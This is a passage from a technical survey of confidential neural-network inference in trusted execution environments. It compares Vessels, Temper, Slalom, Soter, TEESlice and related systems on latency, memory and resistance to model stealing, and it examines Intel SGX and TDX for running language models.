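| Output of layer 4 | 1 MB | 4 | 40–41 MB |
| Output of layer 2 | 12 MB | 2–3 | 20–32 MB |
| Output of layer 3 | 6 MB | 3–4 | 41–47 MB |
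| Output of layer 1 | 16 MB | 1–3 | 47–63 MB |

The output of layer 2 must avoid the weights of both layer 2 and layer 3, so it starts at 20 MB. The output of layer 3 must avoid everything in use during layers 3 and 4, which reaches 41 MB. The pool takes 63 MB and fits. (The published pseudocode would keep each buffer for one layer too long. The example follows the written description instead.)

The plan is good but not always optimal. In the example, the live buffers peak at 54 MB in layer 3, and a different arrangement would fit the whole network into that amount. The plan needs more because the procedure only places buffers on top of earlier ones and never goes back to fill a hole.

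Vessels can also divide a large layer into sub-layers and load its weights in parts. If it loaded the weights of layer 4 in two 20 MB halves, the same procedure would give a pool of 54 MB.

### Loading weights and scheduling requests

The weights stay encrypted on disk. At the start of each layer, the enclave makes an OCALL to fetch that layer's weights, then decrypts them at their planned location in memory. This requires at least one enclave exit per layer, whereas an ordinary framework loads all the weights at once. Kim and colleagues found that the extra exits took much less time than the paging they avoided. Some networks, including VGG-16, also need a rearranged copy of a layer's weights, so the plan reserves a second buffer of the same size.

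A cloud server receives many requests, and enclaves on one machine share a single EPC. Each enclave's memory need is known in advance, so Vessels starts a new one only if the total stays below a threshold. Otherwise the request waits in a queue until an enclave finishes. The operator finds the best threshold for each network by experiment. Kim and colleagues used thresholds of 100 to 250 MB, all above the usable 93 MB of EPC, so some paging was evidently worth accepting to keep more cores busy.

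They argued that the design would remain useful even with several gigabytes of EPC, because many enclaves would compete for it. Lee and colleagues had expected the EPC to grow to perhaps 256 MB. Both groups underestimated how much later server processors would raise the limit.

### What Vessels gained

| Network | Unprotected | Unoptimised enclave | Vessels | Vessels relative to unprotected | Peak memory before and after |
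|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.03 s | 21.56 s | 1.29 s | 1.3 | 274 MB, 29 MB |
| ResNet-101 | 4.83 s | 24.31 s | 7.34 s | 1.5 | 319 MB, 38 MB |
| ResNet-152 | 6.73 s | 32.54 s | 10.77 s | 1.6 | 441 MB, 39 MB |
| DenseNet-201 | 2.54 s | 12.74 s | 4.71 s | 1.9 | 376 MB, 42 MB |
| ResNeXt-152 | 6.88 s | 36.17 s | 11.04 s | 1.6 | 566 MB, 59 MB |
| Darknet-53 | 4.43 s | 23.51 s | 7.20 s | 1.6 | 273 MB, 53 MB |
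| Inception-v3 | 8.34 s | 38.63 s | 16.44 s | 2.0 | 337 MB, 49 MB |
| VGG-16 | 7.43 s | 117.79 s | 50.12 s | 6.7 | 1,121 MB, 156 MB |
| YOLOv3 | 53.05 s | 162.98 s | 132.18 s | 2.5 | 840 MB, 225 MB |

Memory use fell by 73 to 91% and latency by 18 to 94%. Seven of the nine networks fitted into the EPC and caused no page swaps. Their remaining slowdown of 1.3 to 2.0 times includes the planning, which took 0.7 seconds on average and which a server would do only once per model.

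Most of the gain probably came from avoiding paging. Dividing the time saved by the number of swaps avoided gives 24 to 44 microseconds per swap across all nine networks, or roughly 80,000 to 150,000 processor cycles. Kim and colleagues say a swap can take up to hundreds of thousands of cycles. Something else must have helped a little, because at VGG-16's time per swap, the original 3.76 million swaps would have taken longer than the entire run.

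With Vessels, VGG-16 still took 50.12 seconds and made 1.86 million swaps. Vessels plans memory only for weights and activations, and convolution used a separate buffer of over 100 MB. This buffer is almost certainly the 116 MB matrix that Occlumency had divided a year earlier. Cutting it to 29 MB would reduce VGG-16's peak memory from 156 MB to about 70 MB, which would fit in the enclave. Kim and colleagues left the problem for future work.

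The throughput test sent an unlimited stream of requests for 100 minutes and compared Vessels with eight unoptimised enclaves running at once. The memory plan alone raised completed requests by 131% on average, and adding scheduling brought the gain to 195%. AlexNet's 660% gain raises that average, and the median for the nine networks was 148%. When each request used a randomly chosen network, which is closer to a shared cloud service, the gain was 58%. The baseline also makes Vessels look better, because eight unoptimised enclaves compete for an EPC too small for even one of them. An operator without Vessels could probably have completed more requests by running fewer enclaves.

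### Differences reported as speedups

Kim and colleagues state that Vessels improves latency by "1.2-82x" compared with recent SGX systems, but these figures match the differences between overhead factors, not the ratios. The factor for Vessels was 1.97, which is 1.21 less than TensorSCONE's 3.18 and 82.05 less than Eleos's 84.02. Dividing each system's factor by that of Vessels gives ratios of about 1.6 for TensorSCONE, 10 for TF Trusted and 43 for Eleos.

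Even the ratios of overhead factors are speedups only if both systems took the same time without protection. That seems to be true for Eleos, which also ran Darknet. It is not true for the other two, whose baseline was TensorFlow Lite. TensorSCONE's successor, secureTF, had a higher overhead factor than Vessels but took about 0.7 seconds per image with Inception-v3, while Vessels took 16.4. The processors differed, but not by enough to explain a gap of more than 20 times.

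VGG-16 gives a cleaner comparison, because MLCapsule and Vessels both ran on a Core i7-6700.

| Version of VGG-16 | Unprotected | In the enclave | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLCapsule | 0.736 s | 1.145 s | 1.55 |
| Vessels | 7.43 s | 50.12 s | 6.7 |
| Unmodified Darknet, one core and 28 MB | 3.17 s | 84.64 s | 26.7 |
| Optimised Darknet, one core and 28 MB | 3.17 s | 3.47 s | 1.09 |

The last two rows come from Truong and colleagues, who used a newer server processor. Without protection, MLCapsule was 10 times faster than the Vessels baseline. Its enclave version was still 6.5 times faster than that baseline, which ran less efficient code without an enclave.

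The timings cover different work. Hanzlik and colleagues included the time to copy in and decrypt the weights, but not to read them from disk. The enclave times for Vessels include loading the image, the weights and the class labels from disk. Kim and colleagues do not say whether the unprotected time of 7.43 seconds also includes this loading. If it does, reading 528 MB might account for a second or more, but hardly for the whole difference.

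The rest is probably due to the code. MLCapsule used Eigen, an optimised mathematics library, with full compiler optimisation. Darknet can be slow on one core even on a newer chip, where Truong and colleagues measured 3.17 seconds. The two systems' factors of 1.55 and 6.7 therefore cannot show which one manages enclave memory better.

### Lasagna: layers as tasks

Vessels schedules whole requests on one machine, while *Lasagna* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) schedules individual layers across several. Lasagna is designed for edge clouds, which are groups of small servers near their users that several tenants share. It is meant to keep both the model and the user's data secret from other tenants and from the owner of the servers.

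Lasagna treats each layer of a network as a task. A global balancer distributes tasks among edge servers, and a local scheduler on each server decides how to run them. Both are designed to balance two scarce resources, the EPC and processor time. For example, a server with idle cores but a full EPC is poorly suited to a layer with many weights, but it might suit one with few weights and a lot of arithmetic.

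*Secure MLaaS with Temper* (Li, Li and Gao, 2023) describes the local scheduler in more detail. The scheduler uses three ring buffers, which are fixed stretches of memory reused in rotation, so that while the processor computes one layer, the enclave can prepare the next and load the weights of the one after that. This overlap resembles that of Occlumency's three threads.

The 2021 paper reports speedups of 1.31 to 1.97 times for inference in SGX. An extended version, *Efficient and Secure Deep Learning Inference in Trusted Processor Enabled Edge Clouds* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2022), reports a lower range of 1.11 to 1.51 times. Both ranges compare Lasagna with slower ways of using SGX, so they do not show how much slower it was than an unprotected server.

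Temper rebuilt the local techniques in its own system and found that overlapping could not hide all the loading time, because loading a layer's weights sometimes took longer than the computation meant to cover it. For MobileNet, which already fitted into one enclave, the shared buffers only added overhead. Temper competes with Lasagna and so had a reason to find such faults, but the limit on overlapping follows from the design, because fully connected layers do little arithmetic that could hide the loading.

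### Temper: moving activations instead of weights

Occlumency, Vessels and Lasagna all reload the weights into the enclave for each query. Temper divides a network among enclaves on several machines, with each enclave small enough to fit in its own EPC, and loads the weights only once. For each query, only encrypted activations travel from one enclave to the next.

The largest layer of VGG-16 shows why this helps. Its weights take 392 MB, but its input has 25,088 values, or 98 KB. On Temper's test network, encrypting, sending and decrypting data took about 17 milliseconds per megabyte, so transferring the input would take less than 2 milliseconds. Truong and colleagues needed 1.1 seconds to bring the weights into an enclave.

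Keeping weights loaded means that different users must share the same enclaves. Earlier services often built a new enclave for each user, and generating its attestation report alone took almost half a second. Temper adds a leader enclave that checks the others on the users' behalf:

1. The leader generates a key pair and one attestation report that contains its public key.
2. It asks the cloud platform to build the other enclaves, checks that each runs the expected code, and gives them keys for communicating with one another.
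3. A new user receives the stored report and the list of the other enclaves' measurements, and verifies both.
4. The user encrypts a random number under the leader's public key. The leader decrypts it and returns it encrypted under the user's key, which proves that this is the enclave named in the report.
5. The user sends their data, and the leader passes it to the first enclave in the chain.

This took 143 milliseconds, compared with 574 for standard attestation, excluding the time to contact Intel's service. Sharing is reasonably safe because inference does not change the weights or need any record of earlier queries. The enclaves also erase their working memory between uses and send messages whose size and timing do not depend on the data. Users still have to trust the code to do this correctly, since a bug could expose one user's data to another.

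### Choosing where to divide the network

More enclaves mean less paging but more communication. Let tᵢ be the computing time of part i and cᵢ the time to pass on its results. To answer a single query quickly, Temper chooses the division that minimises

Σ (tᵢ + cᵢ).

To process as many queries as possible per server, it minimises

n × max(tᵢ, cᵢ),

where n is the number of parts and the maximum covers all of them. The parts work on different queries at once, so the slowest step sets the pace, and multiplying by n accounts for the servers used.

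The computing time depends on which layers share an enclave, because together they may exceed the EPC. Temper reports that when this happens, every layer in the group slows down. Each layer was therefore timed twice, once alone and once with a program that filled most of the EPC. To estimate the time for a group of layers, Temper adds up their memory and uses the first set of timings if the group fits in the EPC and the second if it doesn't. It can then compare all the possible divisions in seconds, although the initial measurements took up to an hour and a half per network.

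The estimates are not always right. In throughput, Temper's choice matched or beat an older method of dividing networks on six of seven models, but on ResNet-152 the older method was 1.4 times faster. A full search with accurate estimates should have found a division at least that good, if it was among the options.

### Temper's 2.1-fold slowdown

Temper took 2.1 times as long as an unprotected version of the same code, on average over seven networks. It was 2.2 times faster than the rebuilt version of Lasagna. Its throughput per server was 1.8 times Lasagna's with one image at a time, but only 1.2 times with batches of 16, because the larger activations took up more of the EPC.

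The test used four desktop machines with about 93 MB of usable EPC each, connected by a 1-gigabit link. When a neural network needed more than four machines, Li and colleagues ran its parts in groups and added up the results, so those figures are partly estimates. They also excluded attestation. The unprotected version ran on one machine, so a latency factor of 2.1 does not capture the full hardware cost of protection. Throughput per server would show that cost better, but they compared theirs only with Lasagna's, not with that of unprotected servers.

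Temper was also fast in absolute terms, classifying an image with Inception-v3 in 145 milliseconds. Vessels took 16.4 seconds, over 110 times as long, yet its slowdown on that network was 1.97, slightly below Temper's average. Temper used several newer processors, ran six threads on each and kept its weights loaded. It also generated its code with TVM, a compiler that optimises networks for particular hardware, and its unprotected baseline used the same compiler.

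## 2018 to 2026: the missing GPU and attempts to split the model

Temper and its predecessors cut the enclave's slowdown to roughly a factor of two compared with unprotected code on a CPU. Compared with a GPU, the slowdown is far larger. Since 2018, several teams have tried to recover some of the lost speed through partitioned inference, in which the enclave keeps the sensitive parts of a network and an ordinary GPU computes the rest.

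### Why an enclave cannot simply use a GPU

SGX protects data inside the processor and in the memory reserved for enclaves. A GPU is a separate device with its own memory, and SGX has no control over it. The GPU's driver belongs to the untrusted operating system, so the host can read whatever the GPU holds. The host can also read data on the bus between the processor and the GPU. Encrypting the data first would not help, because an ordinary GPU would need the key to compute on it, and the host could read the key too.

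A library operating system does not stop the host from reading the data sent to the GPU. In *Soter*, Shen, Qi and colleagues (2022), a different team from Occlum's, ran PyTorch in Graphene-SGX, which could not reach the GPU from inside the enclave. They started a second PyTorch process outside the enclave and exchanged data with it through unprotected memory, which the host can read. They could also have made Graphene-SGX forward the GPU driver's system calls, but this would still have exposed the data to the host. Each GPU task needs several of these calls, and each call would have forced an enclave exit.

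Nvidia has since built protection into some data-centre GPUs, but consumer cards lacked it in 2024. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives June 2024 prices of about $30,000 for a protected H100 and less than $2,000 for a GeForce RTX 4090.

### The measured gap

Shen and colleagues timed six networks, from a small one with only fully connected layers to a transformer, the type of network behind language models. MLCapsule took up to 36.1 times as long as unprotected GPU inference, though they do not state in the text which network gave this maximum.

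The other much-quoted figure is the 50 times that Zhang and colleagues took from *Slalom*, in which Tramèr and Boneh wrote that the GPU was *more than* 50 times faster. Zhang and colleagues cite this as "up to" 50 times, although their own measurements exceed 50 times on two of three networks. The largest gap in the table below comes from Narra, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Inference in Machine Learning Services Using Trusted Execution Environments*.

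| Source | Network | Enclave's processor | GPU | GPU speed relative to enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh | MobileNet | Core i7-6700, one thread | Titan XP | 56 |
| Shen and colleagues | Maximum of six | Xeon E3-1280 v6 | RTX 2080 Ti | 36.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-18, VGG-16, AlexNet | Core i7-8700 | GTX 1080 | 38, 67, 75 |
| Narra and colleagues | VGG-19 | Xeon E-2174G | GTX 1080 Ti | 105 |

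Narra and colleagues also ran VGG-19 on the CPU without an enclave. The model took 6.5 times as long inside the enclave, so the remaining factor of about 16 in the slowdown comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU.

The gap is smaller per unit of energy. Tramèr and Boneh's GPU drew 85 watts and their CPU 30, so the GPU processed at least 18 times as many images for the same energy.

### Slalom on a 2 × 2 matrix

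Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication. Tramèr and Boneh found that the nonlinear functions between layers took about 1.5% of the computation in VGG-16 on one CPU thread. *Slalom* therefore keeps the nonlinear functions in the enclave and sends every matrix multiplication to the GPU. The enclave has to hide each layer's input from the GPU and check the result.

Hiding the input relies on the layer being linear:

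(x + r)W = xW + rW.

Slalom rounds weights and inputs to whole numbers and calculates modulo a prime, keeping only the remainder after division by that prime. It uses the prime 2²⁴ − 3, but this example uses 101. Suppose the rows of W are (2, 1) and (3, 4), and the input x is (5, 6). The correct output, xW, is (5 × 2 + 6 × 3, 5 × 1 + 6 × 4), or (28, 29).

1. Before the input arrives, the enclave picks a random r, say (98, 40), and computes rW = (316, 258). Modulo 101, this is (13, 56).
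2. When the input arrives, the enclave adds r to get (103, 46), which is (2, 46) modulo 101, and sends this to the GPU.
3. The GPU multiplies (2, 46) by W and returns (142, 186), or (41, 85).
4. The enclave subtracts (13, 56) and has the correct output, (28, 29).

The GPU gets no information about x from (2, 46), because every possible input would give that result with exactly one r, and all values of r are equally likely. The enclave must never reuse r, since two inputs blinded with the same r would reveal the difference between them.

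To check the answer, the enclave uses an algorithm that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. It picks a secret s, say (3, 7), and computes Ws = (13, 37) in advance. A correct output y must satisfy

y · s = x · (Ws).

Here the left side is 28 × 3 + 29 × 7 = 287, and the right side is 5 × 13 + 6 × 37 = 287. If the GPU had returned an answer that unblinded to (28, 30), the left side would have been 294 and the enclave would have rejected it. An error passes the check only if it cancels out when multiplied by s, as (7, −3) would. The enclave keeps s hidden from the GPU, so the chance that a wrong answer passes is at most 1 in 101. Slalom chooses each number in s from about a million values and runs the check twice, which lowers the chance to about one in a trillion per layer.

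The check takes four multiplications on a 2 × 2 matrix, the same as the layer itself, but on a 4096 × 4096 layer it takes 8,192 instead of 16.8 million. The enclave also needs to store only s and Ws instead of the weights, which reduces VGG-16's footprint from 550 MB to 36 MB.

With blinding and checking together, Slalom processed 10.7 times as many VGG-16 images per second as an enclave running the whole network. The speedup was 4.1 times for a simplified MobileNet, because that network does less arithmetic on each value the enclave must blind and check. Rounding lowered accuracy by at most 0.5 percentage points.

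These speeds leave out step 1, and computing rW takes as many multiplications as the layer itself. Tramèr and Boneh recommend the method for queries that arrive at irregular intervals, so that the enclave can prepare while it is idle. An enclave under constant load would gain little unless another trusted machine did the preparation. A larger limitation is that Slalom can't protect a private model, because the GPU has access to W.

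### Origami: blinding only the early layers

Narra and colleagues found that Slalom was still about 10 times slower than an unprotected GPU, mainly because the enclave blinds and unblinds data at every layer. For VGG-16, blinding and unblinding took about 62 milliseconds per image. Their system, Origami, blinds only the early layers and lets the GPU run all the later ones without protection. They reasoned that an attacker could reconstruct the user's image from the early layers' activations but not from later ones.

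Narra and colleagues decided where to stop blinding by training an image-generating network to reconstruct the input from each layer's output, with unlimited queries. On VGG-16, the attack succeeded after the first two layers, failed after the third, and succeeded again after the fourth. The third layer discards information about position, and the fourth apparently recovers enough of it. They therefore required the attack to fail on the two layers after a candidate stopping point as well, and stopped blinding after layer 6.

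Origami ran VGG-19 15.1 times faster than an enclave holding the whole network, compared with 11 times for Slalom on the same machine. Origami still took about 8 times as long as the GPU alone.

Slalom's blinding comes with a proof, but Origami's privacy depends on one attack having failed, and a better reconstruction network might succeed. The GPU also computes the final prediction where the cloud operator can see it, so a hospital that used Origami for medical scans would hide the scan from the operator but reveal the diagnosis.

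### Soter's secret multipliers

Soter addresses the on-device case, where the customer owns the machine and must not learn the weights. Its enclave multiplies a layer's weights by a secret number μ and gives the GPU only the result. With the matrix above and μ = 5, the GPU receives the rows (10, 5) and (15, 20). The GPU returns (140, 145) for the input (5, 6), and the enclave divides by 5 to get (28, 29).

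ReLU, the most common nonlinear function, replaces negative values with zero, which works the same way on numbers scaled by a positive μ. The GPU can therefore run several layers in a row, including ReLU, before the enclave divides by the product of the layers' multipliers, whereas Slalom has to return to the enclave after every multiplication.

Soter keeps the first two operations in the enclave. Each later operation that allows scaling has an 80% chance of running on the GPU. The enclave also scales the outputs of its own operations, because otherwise an attacker could work out the multiplier by comparing the numbers entering and leaving a ReLU in the enclave.

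To check the GPU's work, Soter prepares ten test inputs with known answers for each operation on the GPU. As it runs, it combines them into new tests so that the GPU can't recognise them. Shen and colleagues tampered with the weights 10,000 times, and Soter detected every case, 99.9% of them within ten tests. A few false predictions could still reach the user before Soter detected the tampering.

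Shen and colleagues report that Soter's latency is up to 72.6% lower than MLCapsule's, which makes it about 3.6 times faster. Elsewhere the paper gives a speedup of 1.21 to 4.29 times, and the top of that range would mean a 77% reduction in latency. Most of Soter's running time goes to the enclave. For the transformer, Soter took 760 milliseconds, of which 440 went to the enclave's share of the network, 205 to the GPU's, 74 to checking and 42 to moving data.

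Multiplying the weights by a single number hides only their overall size. The scaled weights in the example are still in the ratio 2 : 1 : 3 : 4. Soter replaces its multipliers from time to time, but this doesn't change the ratios.

### What the exposed parts reveal

Zhang and colleagues tested five kinds of split against model stealing and membership inference. Their attacker fills in the hidden parts from a public pre-trained model, copies whatever the GPU exposes, and trains the result on a small number of queries. The figures below are the attack's accuracy divided by its accuracy against a fully shielded model, averaged over three networks and four image collections. (The text of the paper gives slightly lower averages for the unprotected model, 4.24 and 1.36.)

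| What the enclave protects | Design | Model stealing | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Unprotected | 4.28 | 1.39 |
| Nonlinear layers, with the other weights disguised | ShadowNet | 4.28 | 1.39 |
| The first four layers | Serdab | 4.03 | 1.34 |
| The last layer | DarkneTZ | 3.92 | 1.28 |
| The largest 1% of weights | Magnitude | 3.91 | 1.25 |
| A random 20% of layers, with the others scaled | Soter | 3.76 | 1.16 |
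| Everything | Whole-model shielding | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Soter did best, but it offered almost no protection against model stealing. For ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the copy stolen from a Soter-protected model classified 92.6% of images correctly, compared with 95.9% for a copy of an unprotected model and 19.9% for a copy of a fully shielded one. Li and colleagues later repeated the tests with more networks and got similar results.

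Shen and colleagues reported that Soter resisted model stealing about as well as full shielding. Their attacker filled in unknown weights with random numbers, while Zhang and colleagues' attacker started from a public model. The second attack is more realistic because many companies build their models by further training a public one. That training changes weights throughout the network, so any part the GPU exposes contains some private information.

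Moving more of the network into the enclave stops the leak but removes most of the benefit of splitting the model. Zhang and colleagues increased the shielded share until model stealing did no better than against a fully shielded model. The enclave then had to do 82% to 95% of the computation on average, depending on the kind of split. In individual cases the share needed ranged from 37% to 100%, and they found no way to predict it without running the attacks.

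*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) summarises a further weakness of schemes that disguise weights, which *GroupCover* identified in 2024. Some schemes disguise only the most important weights. The weights of a trained layer form a smooth curve when sorted by size, and disguised weights break the curve, so an attacker can spot them. Other schemes disguise every weight, but weights usually stay similar to those of the public model they started from, so an attacker can compare the two and undo a simple disguise such as Soter's multiplier. Both kinds of disguise add too little randomness to remove the patterns that training leaves. GroupCover instead mixes weights with one another at random.

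All these tests use whole-model shielding as the security standard, because no split can leak less. A split gives the attacker the same predictions as a fully shielded model, plus some weights or activations. Many papers that dismiss whole-model shielding as too slow still use it to define full protection.

### TEESlice: separating private weights before training

The splits above divide a model after training has spread private information through it. Zhang and colleagues proposed dividing it first. Their design, TEESlice, works as follows:

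1. The provider takes a public pre-trained network as a backbone and never changes its weights.
2. The provider adds small private layers, called slices, that connect nearby layers of the backbone. Each is about 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it accompanies.
3. Training on the private data adjusts only the slices and a number for each that measures its importance.
4. The provider repeatedly removes the least important slices and retrains, as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original model's.
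5. On the customer's device, the enclave runs the slices and the nonlinear functions, and the GPU runs the backbone's multiplications. Slalom's blinding and Freivalds' check protect the data that passes between them.

Slalom cannot hide weights from the GPU, but this no longer matters because the GPU receives only weights that anyone can download. The earlier *eNNclave* also put public weights on the GPU, but it kept all its private layers at the end of the network. Zhang and colleagues measured an average accuracy loss of 34% with that design.

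Against TEESlice, the model-stealing ratio was 1.23 and the membership ratio was 1.00. In a separate test with up to 30,000 queries, the difference between TEESlice and full shielding was not statistically significant. The enclave did about 5% of the computation on average.

Speed varied with the original network. The ranges for TEESlice cover four image collections.

| Original network | Whole model in the enclave | TEESlice | Unprotected GPU |
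|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 6.6 images per second | 41–86 | 495 |
| ResNet-18 | 7.7 | 47–65 | 289 |
| VGG-16 | 1.6 | 42–73 | 103 |

Zhang and colleagues report an average speedup of 18.37 times for TEESlice over whole-model shielding, but the VGG-16 results raise that average a great deal. TEESlice used ResNet-18 as its backbone in every test, so it replaced VGG-16 with a smaller network. Running ResNet-18 entirely inside the enclave would already be five times faster than running VGG-16 there. When the original network was also ResNet-18, the speedup was 6 to 8.5 times, and TEESlice remained 4 to 6 times slower than the GPU alone. GPU computation took under 3% of the time, the slices 40%, data transfer 36% and the nonlinear functions 21%.

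Accuracy fell by 0.34% on average, excluding AlexNet, where the new backbone improved it. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 lost the most, falling from 79.9% to 76.8%, more than the 1% the pruning rule was meant to allow.

TEESlice also has requirements that whole-model shielding does not. The provider must train the model in this form from the start, and a good public backbone must exist for the task. As with Slalom, someone has to prepare fresh blinding values for every query, and the timings exclude that work. Zhang and colleagues also assume in their tests that the model returns only a label, which seems reasonable for phones, since all 24 Android apps they examined did so.

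Li and colleagues extended TEESlice to language models using LoRA, which leaves a large model unchanged and trains small added matrices. They report the same protection as keeping the whole model in the enclave. The approach suits a company that adapts an open model to its own data, but a company that trains its own model from scratch has no public weights to leave outside the enclave, so all of its weights would have to stay inside.

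### TensorShield and MirageNet

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *TensorShield*, returned to dividing a model after training, but chose the protected parts more carefully. Their unit is the tensor, a single array of weights, and each one gets a score:

importance in training × (1 − similarity to the public model).

Similarity here means how far the two models attend to the same regions of an image at that point in the network. An important tensor that behaves as it does in the public model gets a low score, because an attacker could obtain it anyway. TensorShield protects the highest-scoring tensors, adding more until a simulated theft does at most one percentage point better than it would against full shielding. It similarly selects which activations to mask by how much they reveal about membership.

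Sun and colleagues report ratios of 1.03 for model stealing and 1.00 for membership inference. TensorShield was on average 4.3 times faster than Occlumency, their whole-model baseline, and at most 16.89 times faster. It was on average 5.9 times faster than GroupCover, and at most 25.35 times faster.

They measured these speeds on the Hikey960, a small development board with Arm's TrustZone, which divides a chip into a secure and an ordinary part. The factors therefore do not apply to SGX. Phone-class GPUs are also much weaker than desktop ones. On this board, small operations ran faster on the CPU than on the GPU, and TensorShield accounts for this when choosing where to run each tensor. The missing GPU therefore matters less on such devices than on a desktop or server.

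The security result warrants more caution. TensorShield chooses which tensors to protect by simulating Knockoff Nets, the attack that MLCapsule's PRADA detector could not catch, and its evaluation follows the same attack procedure. The exposed tensors still contain weights trained on private data, which a different attack might exploit more effectively. TEESlice avoids this risk because the weights it exposes are public.

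MirageNet takes the other route and hides all the convolutional weights. It writes each filter Wᵢ as

Wᵢ = Bᵢ + α₁P₁ + α₂P₂ + …,

where Bᵢ is a damaged version of the filter, the Ps are filters shared by the whole layer, and the αs are secret numbers. For a single weight of 7, the damaged part might be 4, the shared part 6 and the secret number 0.5. The GPU multiplies the input by 4 and by 6, and only the enclave knows that it must add half of the second result to the first. MirageNet also adds decoy filters and shuffles the order of filters and channels, so that an attacker cannot line them up with a public model.

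Zheng and colleagues gave their attacker up to 10% of the training data. The attack's accuracy, again relative to full shielding, was 2.60 for an unprotected model, 2.25 for Soter, 1.14 for GroupCover and 0.56 for MirageNet. This attack did worse against MirageNet than against full shielding because it used the disguised weights. An attacker could instead discard them and start from the public model, so MirageNet isn't safer than full shielding. A fair test would give the attacker that choice, and the lowest possible ratio would then be 1.

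MirageNet ran at 71% of the speed of what Zheng and colleagues call a pure TEE–GPU pipeline, compared with 56% for GroupCover. Their abstract reports a 16% reduction in overhead, but it also contains a leftover note to fill in that number. They published speeds only for AlexNet on two datasets of small images. The method relies on convolution, and they leave extending it to the attention layers of language models for future work.

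## 2021 to 2026: large enclaves and language models on the CPU

Between 2018 and 2023, researchers measured slowdowns mostly on processors with about 93 MB of usable EPC. In 2021 Intel released server processors whose EPC can hold an entire language model. On these chips, a model that fits on one processor runs about 5% slower inside an enclave than outside one. The speed gap between CPUs and GPUs has narrowed much less.

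### From 256 MB to 512 GB

SGX started on consumer chips and then moved to single-socket servers (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues at Intel, 2025, *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*). The enclave page cache (EPC) on these machines was at most 256 MB, according to Intel's *What Technology Change Enables 1 Terabyte (TB) Enclave Page Cache (EPC) Size*. The 3rd generation of Xeon Scalable processors raised the limit to 512 GB per processor, or 1 TB on a two-processor machine. The limit still depends on the chip, as that page and Intel's list of SGX processors show.

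| Processor family | Largest EPC per processor |
|---|---|
| Before the 3rd generation of Xeon Scalable | 256 MB |
| Xeon Scalable, 3rd generation | 512 GB |
| Xeon Scalable, 4th generation | 512 or 128 GB |
| Xeon Scalable, 5th generation | 512, 128 or 64 GB |
| Xeon 6 | 512 GB |
| Xeon D, for small edge servers | 64 GB |
| Xeon E of 2021, for entry-level servers | 0.5 GB |

Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta with 7 billion weights, takes about 14 GB at 2 bytes per weight, so it fits on all but the first and last of these chips. The 70-billion-weight version takes about 140 GB and needs a 512 GB chip. VGG-16 was slightly too large for the Xeon E.

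### What Intel gave up for the larger EPC

Early SGX chips protected the EPC with a Merkle tree, a hierarchy of checks in which each level covers the one below and the top stays inside the processor. The processor checked data against the tree as it read from memory, so it could detect both altered data and old copies that somebody had put back. But the tree took up space on the chip and was hard to enlarge, so Intel replaced it with AES-XTS, a standard form of encryption that needs no tree.

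According to a description of SGX for Linux developers, quoted by Dr. Greg (2020) on the kernel's mailing list, the new method loses integrity and replay protection but allows EPCs of different sizes. An attacker would need an interposer, a device inserted on the memory bus, to exploit the loss. Researchers have since built interposers.

The processor still stops software on the host from reading or changing the EPC, so the loss matters mainly against attackers with physical access to the machine. A cloud customer may be willing to rely on the data centre's physical security, but a provider whose model runs on a customer's premises has less reason to rely on the security of that site, because the potential attacker is the customer who controls it.

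Newer chips offer a partial remedy. Intel (2026) describes three memory-encryption schemes for SGX and TDX, one of which stores a 28-bit integrity value with each cache line, the small block of memory that the processor reads at once. A random change would go undetected about once in 268 million attempts. But an attacker who restored both an old line and its old integrity value would presumably still succeed, because no tree records which version is the latest.

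### SGX leaves consumer computers

Intel introduced SGX on its Core processors in 2015. Hackaday's *SGX Deprecation Prevents PC Playback Of 4K Blu-ray Discs* reports that the data sheet for the 12th generation lists SGX as deprecated, and Inverse's *Intel is cutting Blu-Ray support from next-gen processors* reports the same of the 11th. Owners of new PCs noticed because Ultra HD Blu-ray discs would no longer play. The discs' copy protection used SGX to protect a film studio's secrets on a customer's machine. MLCapsule was designed to solve much the same problem for neural networks.

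As of late 2026, Intel still offers SGX on servers, though it has discontinued it on PCs. Maruccia (2023), in *After deprecation, Intel's SGX technology is still messing with users' security*, noted that Intel was still developing SGX for Xeon processors, and Intel states on a support page that it has no plans to deprecate it on the supported Xeon Scalable models. Intel's *Computex 2026 Data Center Group Press Deck* (2026) lists both SGX and TDX as features of the Xeon 6+, which launched on 1 June 2026, as does Tom's Hardware in its launch report.

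A provider can no longer expect to ship an SGX-protected model to ordinary customers, which MLCapsule and Soter assumed was possible. Older PCs are a poor option because they depend on EPID, an attestation scheme that Intel plans to deprecate once the last Xeon E chips that use it go out of support. TDX doesn't help these customers either, since Intel offers it only on Xeons. A customer with a suitable server, such as a hospital, can still run the model on its own hardware, although the weaker memory protection then matters more.

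Phones have Arm's TrustZone instead. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes TZ-LLM, a system for protecting language models in TrustZone. The secure memory on phones is only megabytes in size, far too small for a language model. TZ-LLM works around this with a small neural-processor driver split between the secure and ordinary parts of the system.

### Confidential virtual machines

Intel TDX, introduced with the 4th generation of Xeon Scalable processors, protects a complete virtual machine, including the guest operating system, from the host's software and administrators. Users can install ordinary Linux in the virtual machine and run PyTorch without a library operating system. *OTRO* (2026) states that a confidential virtual machine is not confined to a fixed-size enclave limited by paging, and can use several terabytes of memory.

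The trusted computing base is larger with TDX than with SGX. With SGX it includes the program, its libraries and a library operating system, while with TDX it also includes the Linux kernel and every service running in the virtual machine. TDX users also have to set up disk encryption themselves, whereas Gramine, the successor to Graphene-SGX, protects files automatically.

### Llama 2 in SGX and TDX

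In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues at ETH Zurich compared the two approaches on the same hardware. For the single-socket comparison, they ran Llama 2 on one of a server's two 32-core Xeon Gold 6530 processors, with an input of 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments) and an output of 128. They stored the model's numbers as either bfloat16, a 2-byte floating-point format, or int8, a 1-byte integer format.

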